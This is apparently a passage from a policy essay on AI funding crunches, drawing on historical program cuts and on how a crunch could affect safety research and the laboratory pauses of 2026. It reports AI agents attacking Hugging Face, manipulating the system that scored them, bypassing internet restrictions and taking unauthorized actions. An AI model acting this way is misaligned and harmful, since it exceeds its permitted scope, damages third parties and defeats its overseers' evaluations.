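Governments have also been among the first to stop funding AI. In 1972 Britain's main science funder asked the mathematician James Lighthill, who didn't work on AI, to assess the field. His 1973 report concluded that AI had fallen far short of its promises. He thought methods that worked on small puzzles would fail on real problems because the possibilities multiply too fast. A program that considers ten options at each step faces 10 billion combinations after ten steps. The funder then cut its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities. The report may have justified cuts that officials already wanted. Britain returned to funding AI in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, largely because Japan had announced an ambitious computing program.

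In the United States, most of the money for AI research came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Congress told the Pentagon in 1969 to fund only research with a direct military use, and DARPA's managers began asking researchers for practical results. In 1974 the agency reportedly cancelled a speech recognition contract at Carnegie Mellon University worth about $3 million a year. Its wider speech program ended in 1976 without the follow-up researchers had hoped for, even though one system, Harpy, had reached the target of recognizing about 1,000 words.

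DARPA returned to AI in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. The agency wanted a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, cut the AI work sharply because he doubted its methods would lead much further. By 1993 the initiative was over, and DARPA had moved on to building faster computers.

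Strategic Computing ended despite having a military purpose and a foreign rival. DARPA had many other projects, so its managers could drop AI without endangering the agency. The researchers worked under contracts that could be left to expire, and, unlike a nuclear program, they left no radioactive buildings to dismantle. Lighthill could also judge British AI from published research, whereas no outsider could have judged the Manhattan Project that way.

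These cuts are weaker evidence about what a government would do if it already owned or guaranteed frontier data centers. Strategic Computing cost about $100 million a year on average, less than OpenAI now loses in a day.

### AI compared with the nuclear programs

| Cause of persistence | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Does it apply to AI now? |
|---|---|---|
| One funder that covers the losses | OpenAI was still seeking part of its $20 billion round on 1 December 2026 | Not to independent laboratories |
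| Spread-out jobs | Data centers in many states, but about 500 permanent jobs promised at Meta's Hyperion campus | Weakly |
| Secrecy | Anthropic disclosed its losses and contracts for its 2026 IPO; OpenAI publishes much less | Partly |
| Military purpose | Pentagon agreements with four developers in July 2025; export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 | Yes, but not to any one laboratory |
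| An agency that depends on the program | The Genesis Mission, begun in November 2025, is one of many Energy Department projects | No |
| Costs that fall due later | About $1.16 trillion of hyperscaler leases that hadn't started in 2026 | Yes, mainly to companies |

AI's military value is the most likely reason for a government program to last. If officials believe that China is close behind, they can justify almost any loss, and they may keep believing it after it stops being true. But they can check China's progress more easily than the Americans could check Germany's bomb program in 1943. Chinese laboratories publish many of their models, and British and American government testers have measured how far one of these models trails the leading American ones. If both countries kept their best models secret, each would have to guess how advanced the other's were.

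China may also be less committed to frontier models than American officials assume. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, says Chinese policy centers on using AI in manufacturing, logistics and public services. A government with that aim could cut frontier training and still claim its AI policy was working.

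Saving jobs is a weak argument for keeping a finished data center open. Hyperion's buildings and power supply cost around $30 billion, or $60 million for each permanent job. Construction employs thousands more, but only for a few years, so builders and their unions have more reason to lobby for new sites than to save existing ones.

Later costs are a bigger obstacle. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, American utilities plan to invest $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, partly to serve data centers. Nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special electricity rates for large customers, and some want to charge exit fees to data centers that close before their contracts end. These fees protect other customers, but like penalties for abandoning a half-built site, they discourage quitting and can keep an unprofitable data center running for a while.

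### How AI differs from reactors

Monju could stand idle for more than fourteen years and still restart, but AI chips would be nearly worthless after that long. If performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, new chips would deliver more than 250 times as much performance for the same money. A government that wanted to stay at the frontier would need to buy new chips every few years, and each purchase would give it another chance to cancel the program. Replacing the chips in Fernhill Compute's $41 billion site would cost about $27 billion.

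The refinancing problem could still arise within a single training run. A government that had paid for three months of a four-month run would probably pay for the last month even if early test results were disappointing. It would then have a finished model and could decide freely whether to fund another, whereas a reactor can remain half-built for ten years.

Frontier laboratories also have paying customers. OpenAI's customers cover about half of its costs, so a government would need to pay only the other half, which makes a rescue easier to afford and to prolong. But falling sales would reveal a failing laboratory much sooner than auditors revealed Monju's failure. Customers might also ask for a rescue, particularly if hospitals or government offices had come to rely on the models, though they would have less reason to ask if a rival offered something similar.

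Fukui fought to keep a reactor that had hardly ever worked, whereas data centers face local opposition before they open. The research group Data Center Watch counted $98 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. That August, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data center linked to Amazon.

The opposition may fade once a site pays taxes. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, gets more than a third of its general revenue from them. A county that relies on this revenue would lobby to keep its data centers open, but wouldn't care whether they trained frontier models or streamed films. Fukui had an interest in one particular reactor, so AI has weaker local support than that reactor did, even where data centers are welcome.

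### Would a Big Tech program last as long?

A hyperscaler resembles the single rich funder in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. It can follow its own laboratory's work closely and pay for another year without persuading a second investor. Mark Zuckerberg kept supporting Meta's virtual-reality division even though it lost more than $70 billion between 2021 and 2025.

Fear of competitors can also keep a company spending on AI, much as fear of a foreign enemy keeps a government spending on a nuclear program. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly on AI was the greater risk. As long as he believes that, losing money on AI won't persuade him to stop. A capital crunch across the industry could, because Meta would risk less by slowing down if Google and OpenAI also cut back.

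But companies can cancel projects much faster than governments can. Apple ended its car project in February 2024, after about ten years and reported spending of $10 billion or more, and moved many of the staff to AI. It didn't need a vote in Congress or a governor's support. Carter tried to cancel Clinch River, but he left office before the project ended.

A new chief executive can also drop a predecessor's project without admitting a mistake. Satya Nadella took over Microsoft in February 2014, a few months after the company agreed to buy Nokia's phone business. In July 2015 he wrote off $7.6 billion from the deal and announced 7,800 layoffs. A money-losing AI program would therefore probably last longest at Meta and Alphabet, where the founders control most of the votes. At Microsoft and Amazon, shareholders could replace a chief executive who refused to end such a program.

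## Whether a crunch would make AI development safer

A capital crunch would probably slow AI development, but there is little evidence that it would make development safer. It would help if it slowed work on making models more capable more than it slowed work on making them safe. But it could slow safety work more, because a company short of money can cut safety research without immediately losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work several times in 2026 but gave safety reasons each time, so these halts are weak evidence of what a lack of money would do.

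### The case for a crash as a brake

The activist Remmelt Ellen (2025), in *Preparing for an AI Market Crash*, calls a crash the "best bet for restricting AI". Ellen argues that if spending on computing power merely stopped growing, AI might improve at a fifth to half of its recent pace. Executives would be busy with their lenders and have less influence over politicians, while voters and journalists would be angry about the lost money. A crash would also give artists, workers and environmental groups, who already have complaints about AI companies, a chance to act together. They could push for limits on computing power, stricter liability and enforcement of existing laws.

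On this view, it's important to act before AI companies become profitable, because a bad year in the markets can stop a lab that depends on investors but not one funded by its customers. Anthropic, whose latest operating loss was far smaller than OpenAI's, may already be too close to profitability for a downturn to stop it.

Ellen thought safety advocates were unprepared, and proposed mobilizing quickly for a crash in 2025. AI companies instead raised record sums in 2026, so advocates whose strategy depends on a crash may have to wait a long time.

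The claim about lobbying is the weakest part of the case, because lobbying costs little compared with training. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. OpenAI now loses about that much in a day. A lab could cut its training and still pay its lobbyists, and Google and Meta would certainly keep theirs. A crash would do more damage to the industry's promises of jobs and growth, which also win it support in Congress, than to its lobbying.

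Past crashes led to new laws, but mostly about finance. The dot-com crash and the Enron accounting scandal led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which tightened corporate accounting rules but did not regulate the internet. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which mainly covers banks, in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. An AI crash might similarly lead to rules on data-center debt and circular deals but no limits on training. If Congress again took 22 months, the world's stock of AI chips could more than double in that time, even if spending stayed flat.

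### Would a crash discredit the warnings?

If AI shares collapsed, many people would conclude that AI had never been as powerful as its makers claimed, and that those who warned about it had believed the hype. Supporters of the crash strategy partly accept this. They expect rules against the dangers of future, more capable AI to become harder to pass, and would rely on complaints about copying, jobs and pollution instead. Rules based on those complaints could still slow a lab, for example by making its training data more expensive, but they wouldn't require anyone to test whether a model can attack computer networks.

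A crash should make predictions of imminent danger from AI less credible if investors leave because models have stopped improving. If lenders withdraw while models are still improving, the fall in share prices provides almost no evidence about the danger.

Safety advocates could also cite incidents from before the crash. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned tasks in a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to manipulate the system scoring them, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* But voters who had lost their savings might pay less attention to this evidence.

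### Safety budgets and the donors behind them

A struggling laboratory may cut safety research because it rarely brings in money quickly. The newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft dismissed its AI ethics and society team in early 2023 as part of 10,000 layoffs. Microsoft was highly profitable and was rapidly adding AI to its products. It kept other staff who worked on responsible AI, but the case suggests that even a rich company may look for savings in such work.

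Some safety work is better protected from budget cuts than the rest. A lab needs secure systems and misuse filters to win business customers, and it could lose its lead if someone stole its model weights. It can more easily postpone research into whether a future model might deceive its testers.

In 2026 the leading laboratories were putting more into safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that in November Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security, and that dozens had moved earlier. But Anthropic had just completed the largest IPO in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call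 for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and OpenAI made its decision before the squeeze, so neither had to choose between safety research and basic operating expenses.

A crunch could also reduce the influence of employees who want their company to be more careful. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry thought a letter from employees had led directly to the summer's training pauses. Researchers have influence partly because they can threaten to leave, and that threat is less convincing when few competitors are hiring.

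Outside the labs, much AI safety research depends on donors who made their money in technology. The biggest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which is presumably mostly in Anthropic shares. Safety researchers already lost one major donor in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it, leaving some promised grants unpaid.

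Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of AI shares and gives away 5% of their value each year. If the shares fall by 60%, the yearly gift falls from $50 million to $20 million. A donor can avoid this by selling some shares early and keeping several years of grants in safer assets.

Smaller grants could also buy more after a crash. If chip rents fell from $3 to $1 an hour, $20 million would buy 20 million chip-hours, more than the 16.7 million that $50 million bought before. Laid-off researchers would also be easier to hire. A crash might therefore hurt safety charities less than their donors' losses suggest, provided the charities still had cash when prices fell.

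### Cheap chips for less careful developers

Anyone with cash could also rent those chips, including developers who do little safety testing. At $1 an hour, a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $350 million instead of $1 billion. If algorithms improve threefold a year, reaching a given level of capability takes a third as much computing power each year as it did the year before. Cutting rents by two-thirds lowers the cost as much as a year of that progress, so a developer with a fixed budget could reach a dangerous capability about a year earlier.

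But a crunch would take money away from careless developers as well. A start-up that couldn't raise $1 billion during a boom probably couldn't raise $350 million after a crash. The main beneficiaries would be developers with their own money, such as states and large companies, and people who modify models that others have trained. Cheap chips may not make much difference to people who remove the safeguards from openly available models, though, because that already costs far less than training a new model.

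### Who would be in charge afterwards

A crunch would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google or Meta, so it could remove two laboratories that have halted training for safety reasons. Google DeepMind showed less sign of slowing down. A day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's latest leap to self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). But OpenAI halted training after its own agents had attacked another company, so halting doesn't prove that it is more careful than Google.

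The table compares the owners that frontier AI might have after a crunch.

| Main owner or funder | Pace | Number of competitors | Outside scrutiny | Ability to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investors, as now | Fast while money is available | Five or more large laboratories | Good for listed companies, poor for private ones | A laboratory can stop, but its competitors continue |
| Hyperscalers | Slower, but well funded | Perhaps two to four | Accounts show spending but little about models | Quick, if the chief executive wants to |
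| One US government project | Slow without money from Congress; fast if officials fear China | None at home | Congress and auditors, but little for a secret project | Easy at first, harder once an agency depends on it |
| Foreign sovereign funds | Close to today's, on a smaller scale | Little change | Funds disclose little | Laboratory decides, unless the fund withholds money |

A pause would be easier to agree on with fewer competitors. A report summarized by Fudan University argues that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind and do little for safety. It proposes that laboratories in several countries stop together, under conditions that others can verify. If each laboratory had an 80% chance of agreeing and decided independently, five laboratories would all agree about a third of the time, while two would both agree 64% of the time. In practice, each would watch the others, which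 could make agreement more or less likely.

A single government project wouldn't need a domestic agreement between AI companies, or the limited exemptions from competition law that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks companies may need to coordinate on safety. The government could also guard model weights in military facilities. This would be a real benefit, given that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

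But the people who controlled such a project would have technology that nobody else in the country could match. A president could use it for surveillance or to hold on to power, and no rival laboratory could hire the project's critics or offer the public an alternative. China might also respond by speeding up its own project, and a reckless leader would have no competitor who was more careful. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says competition helps prevent a concentration of power. The danger is real, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument because a government project could replace it.

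Outside scrutiny is already limited. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the evaluators haven't received all of that access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A government might grant even less access, citing national security.

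A small group of hyperscalers would probably be safer than a single secret government project, because outsiders could compare them and their managers could stop more quickly. But they would have little reason to stop if a competitor was close behind. Since February 2026, even Anthropic's safety policy hasn't required it to pause if it lacks a significant lead. If a crunch eliminated Anthropic's lead over Google, it could therefore also remove Anthropic's obligation to pause.

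### Why laboratories halted work in 2026

Several of the halts affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a reward for good results.

| Laboratory and time | What it halted | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks of reinforcement learning for models it meant to release; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Stronger security and monitoring after the Hugging Face attack |
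| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity tests; higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks | Unauthorized actions by its agents |
| OpenAI, September | Other training and use of tools by its most capable models | An agent had bypassed internet restrictions |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, until at least January | Better protection of model weights and better alignment |

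OpenAI said it paused in the summer because it wanted time to meet its new standards, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It announced the pause on 18 August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some work, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. Press Trust of India reported the reason for OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report on the shelved release.

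Anthropic's latest delay is the most relevant to a crunch because it came during the funding squeeze. The company postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, but that the industry needed to slow down. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the delay was meant to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Alignment means how well a model follows people's intentions and values. Amodei said no specific incident had caused the delay.

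Anthropic had already described the delay in its IPO prospectus, where it warned that safety measures might slow its progress and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The disclosure is more convincing than a blog post alone because lying in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits.

Outsiders still can't check the dates. Tech Trenches' skeptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic also released updated Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its listing. It has since paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

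There is no sign that a shortage of money caused or lengthened any of these halts. All of OpenAI's halts began before lenders turned against AI companies in mid-October. Anthropic reported its delay in a prospectus filed on 26 October, when it had about $131 billion on hand. Its computing bill averaged about $2 billion every six weeks in the first half of 2026, and it could still use much of that computing power to serve customers or run smaller experiments during the delay.

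A shortage of chips is a more plausible influence on OpenAI. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September the company was discussing a voluntary slowdown, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its Astra model was using so much computing power. A training pause frees chips for paying customers, so OpenAI gives up less by pausing when customers are waiting. But nobody has reported that this affected OpenAI's decision, and the company has said that meeting its new security standards caused ["great cost and delays to frontier research"](OpenAI).

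A shortage of money would more likely shorten a halt. OpenAI's adjusted losses come to about $840 million a week, so a six-week delay to a model that would have made it profitable would cost it about $5 billion. It would still owe rent under its take-or-pay contracts. A halt may also worsen the shortage, since shelving a release can make investors more reluctant. OpenAI lowered its fundraising target in the month after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though no report links the two.

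Investors didn't visibly punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning Amodei announced it, but index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining MSCI's global indexes, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Anthropic says it may extend the delay beyond January, which would better test whether a falling share price makes it less willing to wait.

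### When extra time helps

Suppose a dangerous capability is two years away at the current pace of AI progress, and safety researchers finish ten useful projects a year. If flat spending slows progress to 53% of that pace, the capability is 3.8 years away.

| Scenario | Years until the capability arrives | Safety projects a year | Projects finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crunch | 2 | 10 | 20 |
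| Crunch, safety work continues | 3.8 | 10 | 38 |
| Crunch, safety work halves | 3.8 | 5 | 19 |
| No crunch, safety work doubles | 2 | 20 | 40 |

A crunch helps in this example as long as it cuts safety work by less than 47%. Doubling safety work without a crunch would help slightly more, if enough good researchers were available.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must make wise use of the time we gain". He wanted them to spend it on better operations, alignment, testing and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic's delay fits that plan because the company moved staff from building models to making them safe. In a crunch, a laboratory might dismiss both its model-building and safety staff. A crunch would also end when investors returned, whether or not the safeguards were ready.

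Even a planned delay may be too short to matter. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down. He assumes that dangerous self-improvement is six model generations away, which he considers optimistic. Anthropic's rule would then add 84 days in total, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would add about 12 to 18 months.

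Häggström and Amodei disagree mainly about whether researchers can make these systems safe in the time available. Amodei believes they can, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. If he is right, an extra year could be very valuable. If the problem is much harder than he thinks, a crunch would only delay the danger, though people would still benefit from the extra safe years.

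The timing of a slowdown matters too. One common argument against slowing down, listed in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, is that safety work is most useful just before developers build a dangerous system. Researchers can study a model's weaknesses much better once they have a similar model to test. A crunch in 2027 might therefore give them more time with models that aren't yet dangerous, and less time later if investors returned in a rush.

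Suppose a dangerous capability is four years away at the current pace of progress. A crunch halves that pace for two years, and then investors return and progress runs at one and a half times its original pace. The capability still arrives after four years, but researchers have less time to study the last few models before it. The rebound might be weaker than this, because companies that stopped buying chips during the crunch would have to order new ones and wait for delivery.
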